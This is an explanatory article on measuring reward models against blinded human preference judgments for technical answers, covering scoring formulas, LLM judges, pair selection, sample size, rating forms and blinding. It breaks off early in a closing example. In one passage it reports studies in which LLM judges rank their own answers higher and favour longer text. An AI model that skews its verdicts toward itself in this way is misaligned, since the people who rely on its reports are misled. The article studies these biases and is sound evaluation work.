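# Blinded human preference annotation for judging reward models on technical question answering

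## What a reward model does and why people are asked to check it

A reward model is a computer model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single numerical score, which stands in for a human judgement of how good the answer is. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores during training to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Once the language model is in use, they can also have it write several answers to a question and keep only the top-scoring one. People could not score answers fast enough for this work. In a small university experiment described in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a reward model scored about 61,000 answers in a training run of roughly three hours.

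A language model trained on bad scores learns to give bad answers, so researchers compare a reward model's judgments with people's before relying on it. They show human raters two answers to the same question without saying which system wrote which, ask which answer is better, and check whether the reward model ranks them the same way. This comparison is hardest to run well on technical questions, meaning questions in science, mathematics, engineering, computing or medicine whose answers take subject knowledge to check.

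### How a reward model learns

Reward models are built from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one question and a rater's judgment of which is better. Suppose the question is why charging a lithium-ion battery below freezing damages it. Answer A explains that lithium ions enter the graphite electrode too slowly in the cold, so metallic lithium builds up on its surface. Answer B is longer and equally confident, but it states that the liquid inside the battery freezes solid at 0 °C, which is false for the liquids normally used. A rater who knows batteries picks A. Developers collect these choices because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject.

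As Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

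A formula then links scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each item in a comparison has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of an answer is the exponential of its score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.1 and answer B at 1.0. The difference is 1.1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)) ≈ 1/1.33, or about 75%.

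Training pushes these predictions towards what raters chose. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.29 if the rater picked A and 1.39 if the rater picked B. The correction is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is three times as large if the rater picked B. Over many pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the raters' choices.

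Only the gap between two scores matters, so scores of 12.1 and 11.0 give the same 75% probability as any other pair 1.1 apart. Training compares answers only with other answers to the same question, so a score has no fixed meaning from one question to the next. Scores also have no fixed meaning from one reward model to another, so anyone comparing two models has to compare how they order answers rather than their scores.

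The formula also simplifies people's preferences a good deal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some of the limitations: the model cannot represent two equally good answers, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it reduces accuracy, clarity and safety to one number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains a subtler problem. If the better answers in the training data tend to be detailed or polite, the reward model may give weight to detail and politeness even where they have no bearing on the question. That would raise the score of Answer B, the long wrong one.

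The formula is still useful. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used only this formula in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to train eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs, and their 8-billion-parameter model beat all the other open reward models they tested on seven benchmarks.

### Where the scores go

Reward models are mostly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers don't need a reward model for some tasks because a program can check the answer by comparing the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests.

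Yin and colleagues compared the two arrangements by training the same small language model under each. With a marking program and competition mathematics problems, its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. With a reward model and everyday chat requests, it reached 79.2%, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, the version trained with the reward model won 61.2% of its comparisons, against 29.9% for the version trained with the marking program. Another language model judged those comparisons, so this second result depends on how reliable its judgments are. Reward models evidently affect how a language model handles technical material even when the training questions are not technical.

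They can also shape it in ways that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to one reward signal, which was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", but the habit then spread to answers given without it. If a signal rewarded confident but wrong explanations, that habit could spread the same way, and it would be more harmful and much harder for users to notice.

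The most direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and see how well that language model performs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. They and others therefore test the reward model on its own first, against answers that people have already compared.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952, but the method took its present form between 2020 and 2022. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of the same text, then used it to train a language model to summarise. In 2022, the company extended the method to instructions of every kind with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, raters for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 preference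 pairs.

### Reward models and LLM judges

Many developers now get their comparisons from an LLM judge, a general large language model (LLM) that is given a question and two answers and asked which is better. Under a widely copied instruction from 2023, which Lambert reprints, the model compares the answers, gives a brief explanation, and then picks one answer or declares a tie. The model is also told to ignore the answers' length and order.

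The trained reward model has learned from preference pairs and returns only a number, while the judge has had no training for the task and returns a verdict with reasons. The number takes little compute to produce but comes with no explanation of why one answer beat the other, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) observes. Judges draw on broad knowledge but are prone to shortcuts based on style, according to *RightDiff* (2026). Generative reward models fall between the two, because developers train them to write an assessment before choosing an answer.

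Neither kind is better on every type of question. On a set of difficult pairs in 2025, Liu and colleagues' best standard reward model averaged 80.0%, while o3-mini, then a recent OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 86.2% at high effort. On the knowledge questions in that set, the standard model scored 76.6% and o3-mini 67.5%. Both models are old by now, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model that writes out its reasons is more accurate.

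### What makes technical answers hard to check

A program can mark answers to "What is the capacity of this cell in ampere-hours?" but not to the question about charging in the cold, which has many good answers at different depths and no single reference answer to match word for word. One remedy is a rubric, a list of separate criteria that an LLM judge marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that such rewards depend heavily on the judge's quality. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they absorbed in training, so supplying one does not solve the problem.

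Long technical answers are also often only partly right, and the errors may be visible only to someone who knows the exact topic. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with scientists who checked answers about papers they had written. The team identified 20 patterns of error from 68 questions and answers, including invented technical terms and fabricated citations. One answer, about the trial run of a microphone array, was detailed enough to state that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. The expert called it "accurate but incomplete" and said it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons learned about the array, and got the sequence of tests wrong. A language-model developer who read the same answer noted missing detail but did not catch the error in the sequence.

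Good prose can make an answer's flaws harder to notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes human evaluators who trusted fluent, well-structured text and, without noticing, filled its gaps and smoothed over its contradictions. People are fallible checkers too, and a study that relies on their judgments has to be designed to account for this.

### Why another model's verdict is not enough

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a strong LLM judge may miss a reward model's errors. This is a reason to use human experts, even though an LLM judge costs far less than an engineer or a physician and does not get tired.

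Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 language models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. The team then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the key were marked correct, while right answers to questions the key had wrong got no credit. Similarly, a judge model that attributes the battery damage to a frozen liquid will mark answer B as correct.

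The pattern holds for newer systems. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with two "decision models", fast classifiers that return probabilities and write no text. They expected the two designs to make different errors. Yet on the classifiers' most confident errors, more than 85% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the error. About half would have done so if the mistakes were independent. On graded scales, the systems also agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The researchers acknowledge that noise in those labels could explain some of this difference. Most of the graded material was essays and conversation, so the figures may not carry over exactly to technical answers.

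Judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, and had each model rank all eight answers with the names removed. They compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, which controls for the quality of the answer. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average and by almost three places in the worst case. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, which suggests that the models were responding to something in the text, such as style or format. Longer answers also ranked higher, with a doubling in length associated with a gain of 1.31 places. The team's physicians had not finished their own review, so these numbers measure how far the models differ from one another and cannot show which of them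 a doctor would agree with.

Testing reward models can also be circular, because language models labeled much of the available preference data. A reward model trained on those labels and then tested on similar ones may pass because the test labels contain the same errors it learned. Liu and colleagues found a related weakness in training. Extra training pairs filtered only by LLM judges raised their reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which is within the range of chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

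People also make errors, but their errors have different causes from the reward model's, so comparing the two is informative. A simpler reason to ask people is that the model's score is meant to stand in for human judgement, and nobody can test whether it does without collecting human judgements.

### A study in outline

In a hypothetical example, a team has to choose between two reward models, X and Y, for a technical assistant. It gathers 300 technical questions, including the battery question, with two answers to each. Three raters judge every pair, for a total of 900 verdicts, and each reward model scores all 600 answers.

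The team first chooses the pairs and decides what to ask about them. It blinds the answers by removing anything that would show which system wrote them. It recruits raters who know the subjects and decides whether they may search the web, run code or consult an AI system while they work. After the raters vote, the team measures their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, and combines the three votes on each pair into one reference label. It brings in the scores only after the labels are set, and then calculates pairwise accuracy for X and for Y. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the higher score went to the answer the raters preferred.

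## Choosing the answer pairs and setting the rating task

The team in the example plans to use 300 questions with two answers each. It still has to decide where the questions come from, how much the paired answers differ in quality, and what form the raters fill in. These choices all affect how accurate X and Y will appear, regardless of how good they really are.

### Where the questions come from

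A study can take its questions from the people who need the answers. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where researchers enter a question about the scientific literature, read answers from two language models side by side, and vote. The site gathered more than 20,000 votes in its first eight months. About a third of the questions were requests to explain a concept, and a quarter were about the state of the art in some field. One user, for example, wanted to know what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterise for use as medicines. Such questions match real use, but people often ask them because they don't know the answer, so they may not be reliable judges of it.

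Experts can write the questions, which lets a team cover each subject evenly and target points where it expects errors. However, experts may ask about what interests them rather than what users need to know. Online forums supply many questions with human replies, but a language model may have been trained on the thread and repeat the accepted reply.

Tests still rarely use questions from real users. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 tests of systems that search the literature and write long reports. Only two used real users' questions, while six used questions that experts had written or selected, three used synthetic questions, and one started from the abstracts of papers.

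Raters agree more on some subjects than on others, so the mix of subjects matters too. In Lv, Zhou and colleagues' *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the kappa for agreement between experts was 0.50 for law, 0.48 for science and technology and 0.35 for the arts. A team testing a reward model for a technical assistant would do best to sample, subject by subject, from the requests the assistant receives and have experts fill any gaps in the sample.

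### How two answers become a pair

The simplest way to form a pair is to pick two models at random and have each answer the question. Zhao and colleagues do this and give both models the same 30 passages from the literature, so that differences between the answers come from the models and not the search.

The alternative is to draw both answers from one model. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test of reward models for systems that read images as well as text, did this for knowledge and mathematics questions. For each question, a randomly chosen model wrote ten answers, and the pair consisted of one that reached the correct result and one that did not. Both answers came in the same style, so a reward model could not score well just by favouring one system's writing.

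The team removed the 20% of questions on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. Experts then read the reasoning behind the correct answers, and the team removed another 40% of the samples because that reasoning was flawed. A correct answer is evidently weak evidence of sound reasoning, so it is worth having experts check the reasoning even when an answer key exists.

Reward models are mostly used to compare answers from the same language model, so pairs from one model also better reflect that use. Pairs from different systems are better for testing whether the reward model would rank whole systems as people do. The team in the example could take 150 pairs of each kind and report the results separately.

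### Close pairs and easy pairs

When two answers are nearly equal, raters split their votes, and the reward model loses points if it doesn't match a nearly random verdict. Similarity between the systems compared may partly explain why the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on only 55% of their comparisons.

Easy pairs have the opposite effect. Suppose that in half of the team's 300 pairs one answer is plainly bad, and both X and Y get 98% of those right. On the other half, X gets 70% right and Y gets 60%. Overall, X gets 84% right and Y gets 79%, so both look like good reward models, and the difference between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.

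Researchers account for the difficulty of comparisons in several ways. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a test of research systems that work with images and text, took the systems' overall scores into account when pairing them, to avoid trivial comparisons. Frick and colleagues report results separately for easy prompts, hard prompts and prompts that drew similar answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the comparisons harder in *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal writing. They had a language model write answers at three levels of quality and used an LLM judge to check that the levels differed. With some ways of creating the levels, the judge picked the intended winner up to 90% of the time. To avoid trivial comparisons, the team chose a method with which the judge did so 67% to 69% of the time.

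Reporting results by difficulty seems the safest of these options, because removing every close pair would test the reward model on an easier task than the one it will do in use.

### Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree

Two good reward models will rank most answer pairs the same way, and those pairs don't show which model is better. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined only the pairs on which models disagreed most.

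They compared ten reward models on 1,000 questions from general benchmarks, including school mathematics and programming. They first rewrote the questions so that the reward models were less likely to have been trained on them. Five language models from a pool of 20 answered each question, which gave 10 possible pairs of answers per question and 10,000 in all.

To put the scores on one scale, the team stretched or shrank each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For any two reward models, X and Y, it then calculated

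discrepancy = |[X(A) − X(B)] − [Y(A) − Y(B)]|

where X(A) is the rescaled score that X gives to answer A. Suppose X gives the two battery answers 0.8 and 0.5, and Y gives them 0.4 and 0.7. X favours A by 0.3 and Y favours B by 0.3, so the discrepancy is 0.6. If Y had also favoured A by 0.3, the discrepancy would be zero. For each of the 45 possible combinations of two reward models, the team kept the 10 pairs with the largest discrepancy. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then chose the better answer in each of the 450 pairs.

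The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its disputed pairs and the worst on 24.9%. The ranking differed a good deal from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork-Reward-V2 came last, although that family had done very well on Liu and colleagues' seven benchmarks.

Some of that reversal may come from the judge tending to prefer fuller answers. In one published example, the question was what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers correctly explained that mass suicide among lemmings is a myth, but a Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and the judge preferred the longer one.

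The team checked Claude's judgments against those of three language-processing researchers, who compared the answers in 200 of the pairs. The researchers' majority verdict matched Claude's on 94.5% of them. Agreement that high suggests that people did not find these pairs hard, even though the reward models disagreed on them. In most of the pairs, one answer was probably better in a way that people could see but one of the reward models missed.

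When two reward models prefer opposite answers, exactly one of them can match the judge, so their accuracies on these pairs have to average about 50% however good the models are. The ten published figures, which average 49.9%, therefore don't measure how often the models are right in ordinary use.

In the example, X and Y might order 270 of the 300 pairs the same way and be right on 216 of those. On the 30 pairs where they differ, X might be right 20 times and Y 10 times. X's accuracy would then be 67% on the disputed pairs and 79% overall, compared with 33% and 75% for Y.

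Rating disputed pairs is an efficient way to rank reward models. Luo and colleagues repeated their procedure five times with fresh questions and answers, and most models kept the same rank or moved by one place. When they chose the same number of pairs at random, the ranks varied much more. The method becomes laborious with many reward models, since 10 models make 45 combinations of two and 100 would make 4,950. A team that also wants to know how often a model is right needs a random sample, and it can add a few dozen disputed pairs as a separate set.

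### How many pairs to collect

The accuracy measured on a sample of pairs differs from the accuracy on all such pairs by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of pairs. Solving for n gives the sample a team needs for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/margin²

For an accuracy near 70%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 323 pairs. The team's 300 pairs would give a margin of 5.2 points. Reducing the margin from 5 points to 2.5 would require four times as many pairs, about 1,290.

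Small samples give imprecise estimates of a reward model's accuracy. A model that gets 60% right on 92 pairs has a margin of about 10 points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 70%. The same problem arises when a team splits a larger sample by subject. If 300 pairs are spread evenly over five subjects, each has 60 pairs and a margin of nearly 12 points.

The formula treats the pairs as independent. Three pairs built from the same question share its difficulties, so 100 questions with three pairs each provide less information than 300 questions with one pair each. Adding raters makes each reference label more reliable but does not increase n, because a fourth opinion on the battery question adds no information about how the reward model handles other questions.

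Teams should also expect to lose some pairs. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) built *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a set of human preferences for training reward models, they dropped 10% of their pairs because the votes were too far apart and another 22% because the votes averaged out to no preference. A team that loses 30% of its pairs has to start with about 460 to finish with 323. The lost pairs are mostly close ones, so the remaining pairs will be easier than the original sample.

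### Choices, ties and strength of preference

On the shortest rating form, raters only choose the better answer. Yang and colleagues didn't let their raters declare a tie and told them to go with a slight preference even if it felt like tossing a coin, to get the most information from each vote. Forced choice also makes the reference label easy to form, since three raters choosing between two options always produce a majority. But a guess and a firm conviction look the same in the data. Having several raters helps, because they will usually split on a true toss-up.

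A tie option lets raters say that they see no difference. On SciArena, 1,746 of the 20,832 votes (8%) were ties, and another 587 (3%) were "both bad". The "both bad" option is useful for technical questions because it separates two equally wrong explanations from two equally good ones. However, some raters will choose a tie to avoid the effort of deciding, and a pair with no winner cannot count towards pairwise accuracy in the ordinary way.

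Many studies also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Wang and colleagues used six steps, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus an option for pairs in which neither response was valid. They did not offer a tie because they wanted raters to make a choice and look more closely at small differences. Their guidelines match each step to a type of difference. "Slightly better" is for answers that are equally correct and differ only in minor ways such as clarity, while "much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other is not.

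A strength scale lets a team see whether a reward model's errors fall on pairs where people had a strong preference, but it is harder to use consistently. Before any filtering, Wang and colleagues' raters had a kappa of 0.489, which the researchers call moderate. That version of kappa penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more than one between neighbouring steps.

### Rankings and separate criteria

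Raters can also rank three or more answers at once. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts read three reports on the same computer science question and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking yields three preference pairs, but the work is slow when the answers are long. Each set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, or about $25 at the average pay of $31 an hour. The three pairs also share answers, so they carry less information than three separate comparisons.

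In a related format, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this format for most of its questions because guessing then yields 25% instead of 50%, which leaves a wider range of scores for separating poor models from good ones. It also includes questions with several correct answers. On these, a reward model has to rate every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it scores higher if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones.

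An overall preference doesn't show why an annotator chose one answer over another, so some studies also collect ratings for each criterion. Hwang and colleagues had their experts mark irrelevant passages, rate on a five-point scale whether the report covered what they expected, and check the citations behind five to eight central claims. They concluded that overall preferences work best for comparing systems, but that testing how well a judge measures a particular quality requires human ratings of that quality.

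For technical questions, the most useful addition to the rating task may be a simple yes-or-no question about whether each answer is correct. Yasunaga and colleagues asked this for their open-ended questions before asking which answer was better. They could then separate pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer from pairs in which both answers were correct or both were incorrect. A reward model that fails on the first kind of pair rewards false statements, while failure on the second kind may only mean that its preferences differ from the raters'.

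### Preferences compared with rubrics

A full rubric goes further by assigning points to each criterion. Yang and colleagues tested whether this is more rigorous than asking which answer someone prefers.

The team took 30 tasks of the kind that large US law firms handle, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an "excellent", a "good" and an "intermediate" answer to each, following instructions about depth, precision and four other qualities. The team had it write 50 versions at each level so that the result would not depend on one unusually good or bad answer. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, then judged the answers. A lawyer scored the three answers to one task against a rubric written by legal experts, then compared the three answers to the next task in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

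| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of single comparisons that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The correlation in the table is 1 when the pooled judgments put the three levels in the intended order and −1 when they reverse it. For preferences, it is much higher than one might expect from the 66.9%, because pooling many modestly accurate votes cancels out much of the individual error. The rubrics still did poorly after pooling. The better and worse answers received the same number of points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, so most of the criteria did little to separate them.

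The table understates the time difference, because each rubric rating covers one answer and each preference covers two. At these speeds, three raters would need about 29 hours to compare the team's 300 pairs and about 142 hours to score all 600 answers with rubrics.

The answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer could have done well by always picking the longer text. To test this, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the original lawyers returned for 300 comparisons and preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. The team estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the original advantage over guessing. Some of this effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more, but lawyers who took under two minutes may also have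 used length as a shortcut.

The tasks come from law, and the advantage of preferences may be smaller for technical questions, where an expert can often list in advance what a correct answer must contain. The rubrics also came from one source, and higher-quality ones might have performed better. Direct comparison still seems more efficient for choosing between two answers, provided the team keeps the answers in a pair similar in length or at least records the difference. A rubric is better for finding out what was wrong with the losing answer.

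### Preferences compared with single scores

Preferences do not always produce more agreement than scores. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 people judge the same 720 items in two ways. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies, and two people judged it. In one round, they scored each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better reply, or neither, and said how large the difference was. The rounds took place at different times, with the items in a different order.

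The raters agreed with one another about equally in both rounds. When the researchers turned the single scores into preferences, two raters gave the same verdict on 54% of items (kappa 0.38), versus 59% (kappa 0.40) when they compared the replies directly.

The verdicts changed more. The preference implied by a person's scores matched their direct choice only 60% of the time, although most of the mismatches involved a "neither" in one round. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. Disagreement evidently depends on how people are asked as well as on the answers.

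These raters were computer science students judging general conversations, and the researchers had deliberately left "quality" undefined, so experts with precise instructions might be more consistent. Wang and colleagues found that the two formats agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness scores. Even so, when two answers had the same score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A reward model's task is to order answers, so a direct comparison is closer to what the test is meant to measure.

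### Testing the instructions on a small scale

Raters can disagree because the answers are close in quality or because each rater understood the task differently. Trying the form in a pilot with a few raters and a small number of pairs helps a team find and fix misunderstandings before paying for the full study.

Yasunaga and colleagues ran several pilots and found raters flagging points that nobody could settle. One picture showed liquid on a garage floor, and some raters marked answers down over whether it was water or oil, which the picture did not make clear. The team made three changes:

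- Raters were to look for omissions as well as errors. "This is a photo of a person" contains no mistake, but it is a poor reply to a request for a detailed description.
- They were to count only major errors and omissions, and to ignore ambiguous or subjective points.
- The instructions now explained what "major" meant, with separate entries for misreading the image, faulty reasoning and false or missing knowledge.

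The share of answers on which all three raters agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the rate of "non-disagreement" on comparisons between two answers rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Practice may explain part of these gains, since the team compared earlier and later rounds without a control group. Even in the final instructions, the entry for "reasoning error" mistakenly describes an answer with accurate reasoning. Someone who did not write the instructions should read them before raters do.

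A pilot is also a chance to check that the software stores every vote. Only summary results remain from the original human study in *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, so nobody can reconstruct how it counted ties or calculated its reported 69.8% agreement.

### A sample instruction sheet

The sheet defines what "better" means, and the reward model's accuracy will measure how well the model matches that definition. The hardest decision for technical answers is how to weigh a correct but unclear answer against a clear but wrong one. Wang and colleagues told raters to put correctness above formatting and clarity, and the sheet below does the same. Under its rules, answer A about the battery would still beat answer B even if A were terse and badly organised and B read well. The sheet's example uses a different question so that it doesn't give away an answer in the test.

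Raters should read the question first, skip it if it is outside their field, and otherwise write one line on what a correct answer has to say before they look at the two answers. They then read both answers in full and mark each one "no major error", "major error" or "cannot tell". A major error is a false statement, a faulty step or an omission that would leave the reader with a wrong explanation or lead them to do the wrong thing. Slips that would do neither, such as a misspelt name, are ignored. If an answer is so unclear that the rater cannot work out what it claims, that counts as a major error. To choose the better answer, raters compare major errors first, then completeness, then clarity, which decides only if the answers are about equal on the other two. They should therefore choose a correct but unclear answer over a clear one with a major error. For example, suppose someone asks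 why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. A tangled sentence saying that the air pressure is lower, so the water's vapour pressure can match it at a lower temperature, is better than a very clear statement that the cold mountain air cools the water. If the clear answer has only a minor slip, it may still win. Raters should not reward length, and if the answers are equal in every other way, they choose the shorter one. They rate their choice "slightly better" if the answers differ only in clarity or length, "much better" if only one of them has a major error, and "better" in other cases. There is no tie option, so raters who see almost no difference go with their slight preference. They choose "neither is usable" only if both answers have major errors and neither would help the reader. Finally, they give their reason in one sentence and point to the passage that decided it.

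## Hiding which system wrote each answer

Instructions don't prevent raters from expecting more of one system than another. A rater who has caught a company's assistant inventing references may read its answers with suspicion and give a more respected system the benefit of the doubt. Blinding hides the systems' names to reduce this bias. People other than the raters must also be blinded, and blinding can fail even when every name is removed, because a system's writing style can reveal which one it is.

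### Who should not know what

Before voting, raters should not know which system wrote an answer, how the reward models scored it, or how other raters voted. A rater who sees that reward model X gave answer A the higher score may lean towards A, which inflates X's measured accuracy. A rater who sees earlier votes may go along with them, which makes the raters look more consistent than they are.

When raters disagree on a pair, some teams ask another expert to decide. That expert needs the question, the two answers and perhaps the raters' written reasons, but not the scores or the names of the systems that wrote the answers. Most disputed pairs are close, so even a slight bias can decide the result.

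Analysts can also bias the result by choosing which votes to exclude. Suppose an analyst finds that dropping every vote cast in under 30 seconds raises X's accuracy by two points, while a cutoff of 45 seconds would raise Y's. An analyst who expects X to win may choose 30 seconds without meaning to cheat. The team should therefore write its exclusion rules before any analyst sees results by reward model. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, replaced every judgment that took less than 20 seconds, a rule that depends only on response time. Giving X and Y random codes in the analyst's files until the rules are final also helps.

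Whoever prepares the answers will know which system wrote each one, so that person should not rate answers, settle disputes or choose exclusion rules.

### How much a label changes the verdict

Zhu and colleagues measured how labeling texts as human or AI affects people's judgments of them. For each of three tasks, they took 200 texts written by people and had three language models produce their own version of each. Online workers then compared the human and AI versions with no labels, true labels or swapped labels. Three workers judged each pair under each condition, for 16,200 judgments in all.

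| Share of judgments preferring the human-written text | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

True labels raised the human texts' share by 15 to 16 percentage points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22. The paper's abstract gives the same change as over 30%, measured relative to the unlabelled share. The label alone moved the workers' preference, since they had no real ability to spot the human text and guessed wrong 43% to 50% of the time.

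Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023), naming the source had a small effect on how people rated messages and did not significantly change how they ranked them. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which labels made no significant difference to how persuasive or accurate people found a message, although 92% of participants believed the label. But a survey of 3,861 people in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes a study in which people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which.

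Most of this work compared AI with human authors and used short texts that needed no specialist knowledge. The gap might be smaller between two AI systems with different reputations. Experts who can check an answer may also rely less on the name, though they could still use it to judge points they cannot check. A team cannot tell in advance whether its label effect would be zero or 20 points, and hiding the names takes very little effort.

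Labels also affect LLM judges, so a team that uses LLM judges for comparison should hide the system names from them too. In one false-label test from *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini gave the highest single score, 60.7%, to ChatGPT's texts labeled as Claude's.

### A blinding procedure

The team in the example could proceed as follows:

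1. Someone who will not rate answers saves the originals and gives each one a random code. The key that links codes to systems goes in a file that raters and analysts cannot open.
2. That person removes system names, logos, version numbers, response times and file names, along with any tags in web links that name the assistant. Any reasoning that the system wrote before its final answer goes too.
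3. A text search finds places where an answer names its own maker, and a neutral phrase such as "this assistant" replaces the name.
4. The rating page shows both answers in full, in the same font and column width, as "Response A" and "Response B". The letters must not stand for the same system from one question to the next.
5. The software draws the left-right order afresh for every rater and every pair.
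6. It logs the exact text shown, the order, the time and every vote, including changes of mind.
7. The team opens the key once the reference labels and exclusion rules are final.

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a similar website for *SurveyLens* to compare AI-written literature surveys. It shows the topic at the top and two surveys side by side under neutral labels, with no identifying metadata. It randomises the order, lets experts pause and resume, and logs every judgment. Twenty-two experts in nine disciplines each compared 50 pairs drawn from 11 systems. The team also arranged for the experts in each discipline, between them, to see every pairing of systems in both orders, although this was only partly possible in disciplines with only one expert.

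Drawing the order separately for each rater matters because raters may share a leaning towards one side. Suppose they choose the left answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. If all three raters see the same order, the majority will favour the left answer 57% of the time, because voting amplifies a shared leaning. If each rater gets a fresh order, the leaning cancels out on average and only adds noise.

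The log also lets the team check whether raters favor one side. If all 900 votes pick a side and raters have no such preference, about 450 should go to the left, and the number will fall between 421 and 479 in 95% of studies. On a scale from "left much better" to "right much better", an average close to zero similarly suggests no preference for either side. HelpSteer3-Preference, a large public set of human preferences, has an average close to zero.

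### A blinded check of 150 pairs

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used blinding to check whether training with their reward had improved a 7-billion-parameter language model. The reward combines a rubric score, an overall score and the results of small programs that test explicit requirements such as length. The researchers tested whether people preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

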